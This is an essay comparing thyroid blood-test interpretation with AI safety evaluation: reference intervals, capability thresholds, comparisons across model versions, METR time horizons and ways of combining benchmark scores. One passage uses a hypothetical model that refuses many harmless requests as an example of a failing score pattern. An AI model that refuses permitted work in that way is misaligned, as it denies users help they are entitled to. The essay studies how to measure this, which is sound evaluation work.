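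Some AI tests are slow. Trials with human participants take months, and a serious attempt at elicitation by experts in biology or cybersecurity can too. Developers will have to run some of these in sequence, and the thyroid cases suggest how to do it more safely. More than one kind of result should be able to trigger the slower test, so that it still gets run if one earlier test misses a problem. A person who knows how the developer trained the model should also be able to order the test without any trigger, as a doctor can when a patient's history suggests pituitary disease. The developer should decide beforehand what it will do if the first test is abnormal and the second is normal. Israel's programme misses central disease because it does not refer babies with that combination.

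A developer can also measure what its sequence of tests misses by picking some versions of a model at random during training, running the expensive tests on them whatever the cheap ones showed, and counting how often the two disagree. The Turkish hospital had data that could be used for such a count, because its doctors had ordered free T4 alongside TSH tens of thousands of times when it was unnecessary under the rule.

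## Setting the limits of normal

Someone has to decide which test results count as abnormal. A laboratory can compare a patient's result with other people's, researchers can look for the level at which harm becomes more likely, or a doctor can compare the result with the patient's earlier ones. AI developers use a version of each method, usually with much less data.

The methods can disagree about the same blood sample. If a woman's TSH rises from 1.0 to 3.5 mIU/L, most laboratories will report both results as normal, although her TSH has more than tripled.

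### Comparing a patient with other people

To set a reference interval, a laboratory measures TSH in a group of people it considers healthy and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as its limits. These limits show what is common, which isn't always what is healthy. *The optimal healthy ranges of thyroid function* (Xu, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of body mass index. Doctors base its upper limit on the risk of disease and death. If they used the 97.5th percentile instead, the limit would be much higher, because obesity is common.

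The interval also depends on whom the laboratory considers healthy. In *Reference intervals for thyroid disorders calculated by indirect method*, Yildiz and Köroğlu Dağdelen (2022) list published upper limits for TSH that range from 2.84 to 5.32 mIU/L. A TSH of 4 would be abnormal under the lowest limit and normal under the highest. Differences between assays cause some of this spread, since TSH values can differ by 30–40% depending on the technology. But two studies that recruited healthy volunteers and used the same analyser still got different limits, 4.45 and 5.32.

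Researchers also have to decide whether to exclude people with TPO antibodies, some of whom have early thyroid disease. Excluding them lowers the upper limit for TSH. *TSH Measurement and Its Implications for Personalised Clinical Decision-Making* describes a dispute between specialists who favour an upper limit of about 4 mIU/L and others who favour 2. In the cohorts that Xu and colleagues pooled, the 60th percentile of TSH was typically 1.90, so with a limit of 2, nearly 40% of adults would have an abnormal result.

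Recruiting healthy volunteers is expensive, so some laboratories use their own records instead. Yildiz and Köroğlu Dağdelen started with 188,912 patients in Istanbul, removed those with signs of thyroid disease, and obtained an interval of 0.41 to 4.37 mIU/L from the 28,437 TSH results that remained. This method is somewhat circular because, for example, they had to discard every patient with a TSH above 10 before they could work out which TSH results were too high.

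### Separate limits for older people

TSH tends to rise with age, and healthy volunteers tend to be younger than patients. In *Age-related reference intervals for thyroid function tests*, Allen, Blampied and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in Exeter, England. Their reference group was 1,364 adults with no TPO antibodies, no reported illness and no medication. Only 23% of them were over 60, compared with 50% of the 21,286 people whose family doctors had ordered a thyroid test.

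Allen and colleagues calculated one interval from the whole reference group and another from its members over 60. They then applied both intervals to the 10,747 patients over 60.

| Result in patients over 60 | All-adult interval | Over-60s interval |
|---|---|---|
| High TSH | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| Subclinical hypothyroidism | 7.0% | 3.7% |
| Overt hypothyroidism | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The change removed the label of subclinical hypothyroidism from 356 people overall. About 14 others were reclassified directly from overt hypothyroidism to normal, although their blood had not changed.

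Raising any upper limit leaves fewer people above it, so these figures don't show that the new interval is better. That depends on what happens to the people it reclassifies. Allen and colleagues cite a study of people over 65 with a TSH between 4.5 and 6.9 and normal free T4. Within two years, 46% had returned to normal and only 1% had developed overt hypothyroidism. Among those with a TSH of 10 or more, 7% returned to normal and 10% developed overt hypothyroidism. Most of the people near the old limit were therefore at little risk of overt hypothyroidism, at least over two years.

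Splitting a reference group by age also makes each part smaller. The Exeter group had 316 people over 60, so about eight of them had a TSH above the new upper limit, and a few unusual volunteers could have moved that limit. In *Revisiting the TSH range in older adults* (2026), Kogai, Kaga and colleagues report upper limits from Tokyo of 4.64 mIU/L at ages 65–69, 5.87 at 70–74, 5.04 at 75–79 and 8.09 at 80–84. The dip at 75–79 is probably due to chance, and the limit for ages 80–84 depends on roughly the four highest results among 167 people.

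The Tokyo study also shows how an age-based limit could hide a problem. Kogai and colleagues found no significant link between a TSH of 4.23 to 7 and any of the conditions of old age they examined. But people with a TSH of 7 or more had about four times the odds of small bleeds in the brain and three times the odds of sarcopenia, a serious loss of muscle. An 82-year-old's TSH of 7.5 would count as normal for her age, but it would put her in the group with more bleeds. That group had only 26 people, five of them with bleeds, so the finding needs to be repeated before anyone uses it to set a limit.

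Researchers disagree about how much TSH changes with age and why. In the Istanbul records, average TSH did not rise with age. Van der Spoel and colleagues list several possible reasons for the rise seen elsewhere, including a thyroid that responds less to TSH and longer survival among people whose TSH was always high. If TSH rises because the thyroid wears out, the resulting high values would fall within a normal range based on old people. Percentiles cannot show whether the rise comes from wear or from a harmless adaptation.

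### Grading a model against other models

AI developers use the same method when they judge a model by the scores of other current models. Some benchmarks build this comparison into their results. AILuminate, for example, grades models relative to reference systems. Such comparisons help a company that has already decided to use a model choose the safest one, but they are much less useful for deciding whether any of the models is safe enough.

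Every current model might give dangerous help with some task. If so, an average score would not show that a model is safe, just as an average weight does not show that a person is healthy in a population where most people are obese. The reference population of models also changes faster than a laboratory's, which in 2026 is much like it was ten years before. When developers release several better models, an older one can go from typical to poor without any change in its behaviour.

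A developer typically compares its model with only a handful of others, too few to estimate a 97.5th percentile. Adding more models helps less than adding unrelated volunteers would, because many models are versions of one another or come from the same company.

### Looking for the level at which harm begins

Xu and colleagues tried to base the limits of normal on health outcomes instead of percentiles. They combined the records of 134,346 people from 26 cohorts. Researchers had measured each person's hormone levels once and then followed their health, typically for 11.5 years. For the main analysis, they used 13 cohorts with 59,907 people, of whom 18,173 died or had coronary heart disease, a stroke or heart failure.

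Different assays give different numbers, so Xu and colleagues converted each person's result into a percentile within that person's cohort. They then fitted a curve relating percentile to risk. Risk was lowest between the 20th and 40th percentiles of free T4 (typically 13.5 to 14.8 pmol/L) and between the 60th and 80th percentiles of TSH (1.90 to 2.90 mIU/L).

They also compared groups using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 1.20 means that events occur at a 20% higher rate in one group than in the other. The ratios below are relative to the lowest-risk group, which is set at 1, and are adjusted for age and sex, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

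| Outcome | Highest fifth of free T4 | Lowest fifth of TSH |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular event or death | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) | 1.07 (1.02–1.12) |
| Death from any cause | 1.34 (1.20–1.49) | 1.09 (1.05–1.14) |
| Death from cardiovascular disease | 1.57 (1.31–1.89) | 1.07 (0.99–1.16) |

Free T4 predicted these outcomes better than TSH did. TSH isn't necessarily the better guide to heart disease, even if it is the better test for a failing gland.

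Some of the added risk occurred at free T4 levels well inside the usual interval, which at many laboratories extends up to 22 pmol/L. Ten-year risk was more than 5 percentage points higher in women aged 70 or over with a free T4 above about 17.6 pmol/L, and in men of that age with a level above about 16.7 pmol/L.

These data still can't show that moving a patient into the lowest-risk range would help her. For example, van der Spoel and colleagues report that smokers have lower TSH and slightly higher free T4. Smokers also die younger, so high free T4 would predict early death even if it did no harm. Xu and colleagues adjusted for smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol, which weakened the free T4 results only slightly. But some cohorts had no data on some of these factors, so the researchers had to estimate the missing values, and they could not adjust for causes that nobody had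 measured.

A person whose body keeps free T4 at 14 may also differ from a person who reaches 14 by taking tablets. To find out whether changing the level helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different hormone levels and follow them for years. Xu and colleagues note that such long-term trials are lacking.

Even perfect data would not settle where to set the limits. Risk rises gradually with free T4, so there is no natural cutoff, and somebody has to choose how much added risk is acceptable. They also have to choose which harms count, since thyroid hormone affects bone and liver as well as the heart. Xu and colleagues don't propose treating everyone outside the lowest-risk range, a group that by definition includes 80% of people for either hormone.

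### Thresholds based on a threat model

A capability threshold is the AI version of a limit based on outcomes. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI model to cause harm, what steps they would need to take, and which steps the AI model could make easier. The developer then sets the threshold at the level of capability where the AI model would make a serious difference. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have this form.

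The main weakness of the comparison is that AI evaluation lacks the large populations with known outcomes that medicine has. Xu and colleagues could relate free T4 to thousands of deaths, but no one has a record of thousands of models, their scores and the disasters that followed. Such a record would be undesirable for the worst harms, because they would have to happen first. The thyroid cohorts also needed a decade of follow-up, while a developer may replace a model within months. A developer therefore has to argue step by step from a test score to a harm that has never happened.

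Most safety benchmarks do little to help with this argument. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that only 79 (38%) based their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. In 166 (79%), the main result was a pass rate or something similar, which counts a mildly rude reply and a dangerous one as the same failure. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

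Even a benchmark with a respectable definition of harm may not measure how much harm occurs. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score, for example, doesn't necessarily halve the harm that users experience. They suggest starting with how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

In the paper's example, a model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. Self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of real queries, and requests for sexual content about 5.9%. By the formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in every 90,000 queries and a request for sexual content about once in every 110. (The paper prints a lower frequency for sexual content, which does not follow from its inputs.) The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the estimated frequencies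 differ about 800-fold. A developer would still have to weigh severity, because one bad reply about self-harm could matter more than hundreds about sex.

Yu and colleagues also estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform each year. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6%, a 1% share of relevant attacks among queries, a 0.2% chance of legal action, 3.6 million queries and average damages of $31,591. The product is about $14,000. This method makes each assumption visible, but it also multiplies the errors. If four of the five figures were each a third of their true value, the true cost would be 81 times the estimate.

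A third example shows that the same score can imply very different amounts of harm. In simulated conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each gave substandard replies 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's model was about 14 times as great, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. They had no data on what happened to real teenagers, so this is an estimate of exposure and cannot replace a cohort study.

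For rare and catastrophic harms, a developer doesn't have reliable figures for exposure. It can run a controlled trial to measure, rather than assume, whether a model helps novices with one step of a dangerous task, but it still has to rely on judgement for the other steps.

### Comparing a patient with her own past

Healthy people keep their thyroid hormones near a personal level, or set point. Genes account for 30–65% of the variation between people in TSH and free T4, according to Van Uytfanghe and colleagues. Set points can also shift with age, weight, pregnancy and illness. For reasons like these, *Homeostatic Control of the Thyroid–Pituitary Axis* (Hoermann, Midgley and colleagues, 2015) argues that TSH has no fixed norm.

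The index of individuality measures how personal a test result is:

index of individuality = CV within a person ÷ CV between people

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. If the index is low, each person's results stay within a small part of the population's range, so a large change for one person can go unnoticed because it still falls within that range. According to *The Use of TSH in Determining Thyroid Disease*, population intervals are fairly unreliable for detecting change in an individual when the index is below about 0.6.

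In *Biological variation of thyroid stimulating hormone, free triiodothyronine and free thyroxine*, Yıldız, Özkanay and colleagues (2025) took blood from 21 healthy Turkish volunteers once a week for five weeks and compared the results with those of a European meta-analysis.

| Test and source | CV within a person | CV between people | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSH, Turkish volunteers | 22.3% | 26.6% | 0.84 |
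| TSH, European meta-analysis | 17.9% | 36.1% | 0.50 |
| Free T4, Turkish volunteers | 5.1% | 8.2% | 0.61 |
| Free T4, European meta-analysis | 4.8% | 8.0% | 0.60 |

The two indexes for TSH fall on opposite sides of 0.6, but 21 people are too few to show whether the true index is above or below it. The confidence interval for the variation between the Turkish volunteers allows an index anywhere from about 0.56 to 1.16.

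A doctor with two results from the same patient can use the reference change value (RCV), the smallest change that is unlikely to be ordinary fluctuation:

RCV = z × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the variation of the assay and CV_I is the variation within a person. The formula includes √2 because both results fluctuate, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. Yildiz and Köroğlu Dağdelen used 7.2% for CV_A and 17.7% for CV_I, which gives an RCV of 53%, so a rise from 1.0 to more than 1.53 is probably real.

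TSH values are skewed towards the high end, so Yıldız and colleagues used a logarithmic version. They also used a less strict z of about 1.64. Their limits were a rise of 68% or a fall of 40%, which are equivalent because a TSH that rises 68%, from 1.0 to 1.68, must fall 40% to return to 1.0. Across the studies they list, the smallest significant rise ranged from 51% to 97%.

The woman whose TSH went from 1.0 to 3.5 had a rise of 250%. If her TSH varies as much as the Turkish volunteers' did, a rise this large would happen by chance about once in 30,000 pairs of tests. With the figures from the most variable study, it would happen about once in 800 pairs.

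Those figures assume similar conditions for both tests, but hers may have been years apart. Suppose a change of assay added 40%, and the first test was in spring and the second in autumn, when average TSH was 25% higher in a Belgian study that van der Spoel and colleagues describe. Removing both effects reduces 3.5 to 2.0. Her TSH would still have doubled, which is just beyond the widest of the published limits.

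Free T4 could help to confirm the change. In the earlier example, TSH rose about 3.5-fold while free T4 fell 19%, from 16 to 13 pmol/L. That fall exceeds the 12.7% limit that Yıldız and colleagues calculated for free T4, but not the 20.7% limit from Istanbul, where the assay was less precise. Both hormones may have changed significantly while both results stayed normal.

It is less clear whether the change matters. Her TSH of 3.5 is normal by her laboratory's interval. It is a little above the lowest-risk range in the outcome data, but Xu and colleagues found no consistent increase in risk at high TSH. Only her own baseline suggests a problem, and *The Use of TSH in Determining Thyroid Disease* notes a lack of evidence that people outside their personal range become ill or die more often. The baseline could also be misleading, because severe illness can lower TSH. If she was very ill at the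 first test, the rise to 3.5 may reflect her recovery.

In practice, few patients have a good baseline. Van der Spoel and colleagues consider it unfeasible to test everyone repeatedly to establish personal ranges. Even when earlier results exist, many doctors don't know how to use them. Yıldız and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3.5% of clinicians knew about biological variation.

### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

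AI developers usually have earlier results to compare against, because they run many of the same tests on each new model. Anthropic, for example, compared its September model with Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Developers can also measure ordinary fluctuation more easily than a doctor can, by running the same test on the same model many times.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the old version of a model gave harmful replies to 9 of 300 test prompts (3%) and the new version to 15 (5%). That sounds like a considerable deterioration. But if the prompts are independent, the smallest significant difference is

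1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 300 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300) ≈ 3.1 percentage points,

so the rise of 2 points could easily be chance. The developer would need roughly 740 prompts before a difference of that size became significant.

A new version of a model is more like a patient's younger sister than the same patient a year later, because developers may have trained it on different data or built it differently. A change in score shows that the two models differ, but there is no set point that the new one has departed from.

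Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a gradual decline in safety. If harmful replies become 20% more frequent with each release, each increase may look minor, but after five releases the rate will be about 2.5 times the original. Developers can catch this by keeping one old model as a permanent reference and testing every new one against it.

Comparing a model with earlier ones has a great advantage, because errors that affect all the models alike tend to cancel out. For example, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error in those times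 could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A patient who always uses the same laboratory benefits in the same way, because an assay that reads 30% high will do so every time.

Some thresholds depend on a developer's own past. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one that Anthropic adopted in July 2026. The company reaches it when AI capabilities are progressing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied progress at Anthropic and estimated it at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

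That range extends well to either side of the threshold, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks it has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The answer also depends on the baseline. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, a comparison with that period understates the acceleration.

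### When a model outgrows the test

Every test has a measuring range. The woman with the damaged pituitary had so little free T4 that the assay could show only that her level was below its lower limit. If a sample is too concentrated to measure, a laboratory can dilute it, measure it again and multiply the result by the dilution factor. AI evaluators have no equivalent of dilution, so if a model passes nearly every task, they need harder tasks.

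The tasks behind METR's original time-horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and says the test could hardly distinguish between levels of capability in that range. If a developer had set a safety threshold at 40 hours, this result could not have shown whether the model was above or below it.

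The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A threshold set at ten times the previous model's horizon would require more improvement in some parts of the scale than in others.

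In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original plot. At that rate, a task suite twice as long as necessary has room for only about four months of progress. Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate, because few people will spend several days on one, and evaluators often have to guess how long it would take.

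Some of the new tasks test judgement instead of the ability to complete long tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks leave plenty of room for later models to score higher, but they depend on human graders, who may disagree about what a good answer is.

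## Combining the results

TSH and free T4 can each be low, normal or high, so the two tests together have nine possible combinations of results. Choi, Lee and Lee (2022), in *Patient Population and Test Utilization for Thyroid Function in Local Clinics*, counted how often each combination occurred in 38,447 blood samples from Korean clinics and hospitals. The table shows the percentage of samples with each combination and its usual interpretation. Hyperthyroidism means an overactive thyroid.

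| | Low free T4 | Normal free T4 | High free T4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High TSH** | Overt hypothyroidism (2.3%) | Subclinical hypothyroidism (10.3%) | TSH-secreting tumour, resistance to thyroid hormone, irregular use of tablets, or interference (0.1%) |
| **Normal TSH** | Central hypothyroidism, or illness elsewhere in the body (3.8%) | Normal thyroid function (71.2%) | Interference, TSH-secreting tumour, or resistance to thyroid hormone (1.6%) |
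| **Low TSH** | Central hypothyroidism, severe illness, or recent treatment for hyperthyroidism (0.3%) | Subclinical hyperthyroidism (5.9%) | Overt hyperthyroidism (4.5%) |

The feedback loop accounts for five of these combinations, which make up 94% of the samples. The other four should be rare if the loop is working and both measurements are right.

An unusual combination of results usually has an ordinary explanation. A normal TSH with a low free T4 can indicate central hypothyroidism, but that condition is so rare that a random group of 38,447 people would include about two cases at most. Yet 1,443 of the Korean samples had this combination. By definition, 2.5% of healthy people have a free T4 below the reference interval, which would explain about half of these results. Illness, pregnancy and drugs may explain many of the rest, but the laboratory had too little clinical information to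 tell.

Some patients need a third measurement, T3. MSD Manuals' *Results of Thyroid Function Tests in Various Clinical Situations* includes T3 toxicosis, in which TSH is low and free T4 is normal but T3 is high. The grid would classify such a patient as subclinical. Of the 1,341 Korean samples with a low TSH, a normal free T4 and a T3 measurement, 65 had a high T3.

### Why doctors don't average the results

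Suppose a laboratory converted each result to the number of standard deviations above or below the mean, then averaged the converted results. A woman with overt hypothyroidism might have a TSH of +4 and a free T4 of −4, which would average to 0 and look normal.

The laboratory could reverse the sign of free T4, so that a high score on either test suggested hypothyroidism. Her average would then be 4. But a patient with central hypothyroidism who had a TSH of −1 and a free T4 of −3 (3 after the reversal) would average only 1, well within the usual limits of −2 and 2. Her low TSH would bring her average closer to normal, even though it is the sign that her pituitary has failed.

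Including TPO antibodies in the average would make it more misleading. Someone with two average hormone levels (scores of 0) and an antibody score of +9 would have a combined score of 3, so the laboratory would report abnormal thyroid function even though the person's thyroid function is normal. Antibodies point to a cause and a future risk, so doctors read them alongside the two hormone results instead of averaging them in.

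*Resistance to Thyroid Hormone Beta or Thyroid-Stimulating Hormone (TSH)-Secreting Pituitary Adenoma* describes a 27-year-old woman who had taken levothyroxine on and off for presumed hypothyroidism. Her TSH was 8.31, about twice the upper limit, and her TPO antibodies were 14 times their upper limit. Those two results look like ordinary autoimmune hypothyroidism. But her free T4 was 27.7 pmol/L, above the upper limit of 22, even though she had stopped taking levothyroxine. An ultrasound scan showed signs of thyroiditis (an inflamed thyroid), which fitted the antibody result but did not explain why her TSH was high when her free T4 was also high. Her doctors had to consider assay interference, a pituitary tumour and inherited resistance to thyroid hormone.

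### When the results disagree

*Approach to the Patient With Raised Thyroid Hormones and Nonsuppressed TSH* (Moran, Schoenmakers and colleagues, 2023) describes a 19-year-old with anxiety, palpitations and insomnia. Her free T4 was 24 pmol/L, far above the upper limit of 14, which suggested an overactive thyroid. But her TSH was 1.8, and a healthy pituitary exposed to that much thyroid hormone would have almost stopped releasing TSH. Either one of the measurements was wrong or her pituitary was not responding normally.

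Her mother, whose doctors were investigating her fatigue, had the same free T4 and a TSH of 3.5, which suggests an inherited cause. One possible cause is a variant of the blood protein albumin that makes many assays overstate free T4 in healthy people. A doctor who saw only the daughter's free T4 might have treated her for hyperthyroidism, while her TSH alone would have seemed normal.

Timing can also make results conflict. Free T4 rises within hours of a dose of levothyroxine, while TSH takes weeks to adjust. If a patient often forgets her tablets but takes them just before a blood test, both her free T4 and her TSH may be high. *The Use of TSH in Determining Thyroid Disease* warns that a doctor who saw only the TSH would wrongly raise her dose.

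Doctors can also misread a disagreement between tests. Another of Moran and colleagues' patients, a 64-year-old man, had a free T4 of 31 (upper limit 20) and a TSH of 1.2. A scan showed an abnormality in his pituitary, and his doctors treated him for a presumed TSH-secreting tumour. Five months later his free T4 was still high, at 32. *2026 ETA guideline on interference in immunoassay measurements* (Campi, Feldt-Rasmussen and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering interference whenever thyroid results conflict with each other or with the patient's condition. Doctors should start specialist investigations for rare tumours and inherited resistance to thyroid hormone only after a laboratory specialist has ruled out interference.

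### Two normal results that don't fit together

A pair of results can be abnormal even when each is within its own range. Suppose a man has a TSH of 0.6 mU/L (laboratory range 0.4 to 4.0) and a free T4 of 12 pmol/L (laboratory range 9 to 20). The grid classes him as normal. But his free T4 is fairly low, so a healthy pituitary should be releasing more TSH.

Jostel's TSH index puts a number on this mismatch. Jostel, Ryder and Shalet (2009), in *The use of thyroid function tests in the diagnosis of hypopituitarism*, used 9,519 sets of thyroid results from one institution to estimate how far free T4 suppresses TSH. They found that the logarithm of TSH fell by 0.1345 for each extra 1 pmol/L of free T4. The index adds this suppression back:

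TSH index = ln(TSH) + 0.1345 × free T4

The reference range is 1.3 to 4.1. This man's index is −0.51 + 1.61 = 1.10, which is too low. With the same TSH and a free T4 of 18, it would be 1.91, which is normal. The index has to be calculated with the natural logarithm, as in *Central sensitivity to thyroid hormones is reduced in youths with overweight*. With a base-10 logarithm, this man's index would be 1.39, which would wrongly appear normal.

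The index assumes that the pituitary responds weakly to a fall in free T4. Under its formula, TSH should rise by about 14% for each 1 pmol/L drop, but in the earlier example of a woman with a failing thyroid, it rose by 52%. Her index would climb from 2.6 to 4.2 as her free T4 fell from 16 to 10, putting her above the range even though her pituitary is healthy. The same assumption can hide a weak pituitary, because at a free T4 of 9, a TSH just above about 1.1 is enough to keep the index within the range.

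The index also depends on the assay. Moran and colleagues list free T4 ranges of 7.7–15.1 on one analyser and 13.5–24.3 on another. A patient whose free T4 is in the middle of the range on both analysers would have an index about 1 point higher on the second, and the reference range for the index is only 2.8 points wide.

Researchers have validated the index only in adults, and it also falls in some patients who are ill for other reasons. It may add little to free T4 alone. *Predicting development of ipilimumab-induced hypophysitis* compared the two as predictors of pituitary inflammation in people taking the cancer drug ipilimumab. Given one random patient who developed the inflammation and one who did not, the index before the third round of treatment would have ranked the first as more at risk 84.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for free T4 alone.

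In *Measurement of Serum Free Thyroxine Index May Provide Additional Case Detection*, Pantalone, Hatipoglu and colleagues (2015) diagnosed four patients with central hypothyroidism although their TSH and free T4 were both in range. They relied on a different calculation, the free thyroxine index, which divides total T4 by a measure of how much T4 the blood proteins can bind. The last column below applies Jostel's formula to the patients' published results, after converting free T4 to pmol/L.

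| Patient | TSH (0.4–5.5) | Free T4, ng/dL (0.7–1.8) | Free thyroxine index (6–11) | Jostel's index (1.3–4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 55 | 0.92 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| Man, 36 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 1.40 |
| Man, 60 | 4.06 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 2.61 |
| Man, 62 | 5.44 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 2.91 |

Jostel's index would have flagged only the first patient. She had chronic fatigue, weight gain, constipation and thinning hair, and her TSH had been normal many times. She asked for more tests, and her free T4 was right at the lower limit. Her doctors then examined her pituitary and found a tumour that had raised her level of the hormone prolactin to about 100 times the upper limit. She improved after starting both levothyroxine and a drug for the tumour, so it is hard to say how much the levothyroxine helped.

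These cases don't show that the free thyroxine index is the better test, because Pantalone and colleagues chose patients whose index was low. They also say that values between 5 and 6 are not uncommon in people without pituitary disease. Nobody tested the four patients for TPO antibodies, so the two men with the higher TSH results might have had early disease of the thyroid itself.

All four patients had a pituitary tumour and a free T4 in the lower part of its range. For this situation, Howlett (2017) recommends a rule that needs no formula, which is to keep a high index of suspicion when free T4 is low-normal in someone with a large pituitary mass or a history of pituitary surgery or radiotherapy.

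### False alarms from a long panel

If looking at results together can reveal so much, it is tempting to order more of them. But each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a healthy person. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them are all normal is 0.95ⁿ, so

chance of at least one abnormal result = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

That is 14% for 3 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20.

Houben, van der Weijden and colleagues (2010) followed 87 Dutch primary care doctors who ordered blood tests for patients with a possible illness (*Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management*). The 1,163 patients with results had an average of 9.9 tests, and 742 of them (64%) had at least one abnormal result, compared with the 40% that the formula predicts.

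The gap probably exists mainly because many of these patients were ill. Before seeing the results, the doctors thought disease was at least possible in 57% of the patients. Reference intervals based on younger, healthier people would also add abnormal results.

In healthy people, the formula can err the other way and overestimate how many will have an abnormal result. Houben and colleagues cite a screening programme in which 20.6% of healthy people had an abnormality on a battery of eight tests, compared with a predicted 34%. Related tests tend to be abnormal in the same people, which leaves more people with no abnormality. For some tests, only a high result may count as abnormal. If that were true of all eight, each would flag 2.5% of healthy people and the formula would predict 18%.

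The Dutch doctors read abnormal results as normal in about two thirds of the patients they had thought probably healthy, but in only a fifth of those they had thought definitely ill. This is roughly what doctors should do given the pretest probabilities, although the abnormalities may also have been milder in the patients who seemed well. Some false alarms still led to more testing. When doctors had ordered tests only for reassurance, 8.8% of patients with an abnormal result had further investigations, compared with none of those whose results were all normal.

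A laboratory could prevent most of these false alarms by widening its normal limits. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% with ten independent tests, each test could flag only about 0.5% of healthy people. The panel would then miss more mild disease, including disease that a single well-chosen test with the usual limits would have found.

### Three ways to combine AI test results

AI evaluators can average the results of a battery, set a minimum score for each test, or write rules about particular patterns of results. The choice of method can decide which of two models passes. Suppose a company is comparing models A and B on four tests scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

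| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 84 | 99 |
| Resists attempts to get round its refusals | 82 | 97 |
| Answers harmless requests | 86 | 52 |
| Protects private data | 84 | 88 |
| **Mean** | **84** | **84** |
| **Lowest score** | **82** | **52** |

The models have the same average score. If the company requires at least 70 on every test, A passes and B fails. A pattern rule might flag any model that refuses more than 95% of harmful requests but answers fewer than 75% of harmless ones. B fails this rule too, and the pattern suggests that it refuses too readily.

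If B's developer raised only its score on harmless requests, from 52 to 72, B's mean would rise to 89, above A's, and B would meet every minimum. It would still refuse more than a quarter of harmless requests. Only the pattern rule would flag it, because, as with the man whose TSH index was low, the combination of results is unacceptable even though each result is acceptable on its own.

Averaging works well when several tests measure the same thing, because their random errors partly cancel, but it works badly when a good result on one test can't make up for a bad result on another. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, give the example of a patient who once had the chemotherapy drug bleomycin. Even years later, high oxygen levels under anaesthetic can cause her fatal lung damage. An AI-written summary of her records could omit the bleomycin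 treatment and still score very well on average if everything else in it was accurate.

Minimums prevent this kind of compensation, but they have the same problem as a long panel. If each of 46 independent tests wrongly failed 5% of acceptable models, 91% of acceptable models would fail at least one. Lowering the minimums would avoid that but let more bad models through. It makes more sense to set strict minimums for the few tests where failure would be unacceptable and to repeat any test that a model narrowly fails.

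To write a rule for interpreting a pattern of results, evaluators need to know how the results should relate. Endocrinologists know this for TSH and free T4, which have only nine combinations of low, normal and high. Ten tests with three possible results each have 59,049 combinations, and nobody knows what most of them would mean. Evaluators can write sensible rules for a few pairs of tests at most. They should write them before seeing the results, because afterwards they could easily invent a reassuring explanation for almost any pattern.

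When there is no rule for combining test results, disagreement between them can at least prompt a closer look. Clegg and colleagues propose combining several weighted measures and sending a case to a human reviewer when the automated evaluators disagree. This helps only if the evaluators don't all make the same mistake.

### The case for a single grade

MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, built its AILuminate benchmark around an overall grade. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that version 1.0 is meant to help people without technical training make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy or release a system. A buyer has to reach one decision from all the results, so if the benchmark's designers don't combine them, the buyer will do it by guesswork, perhaps giving most weight to whichever result is easiest to understand.

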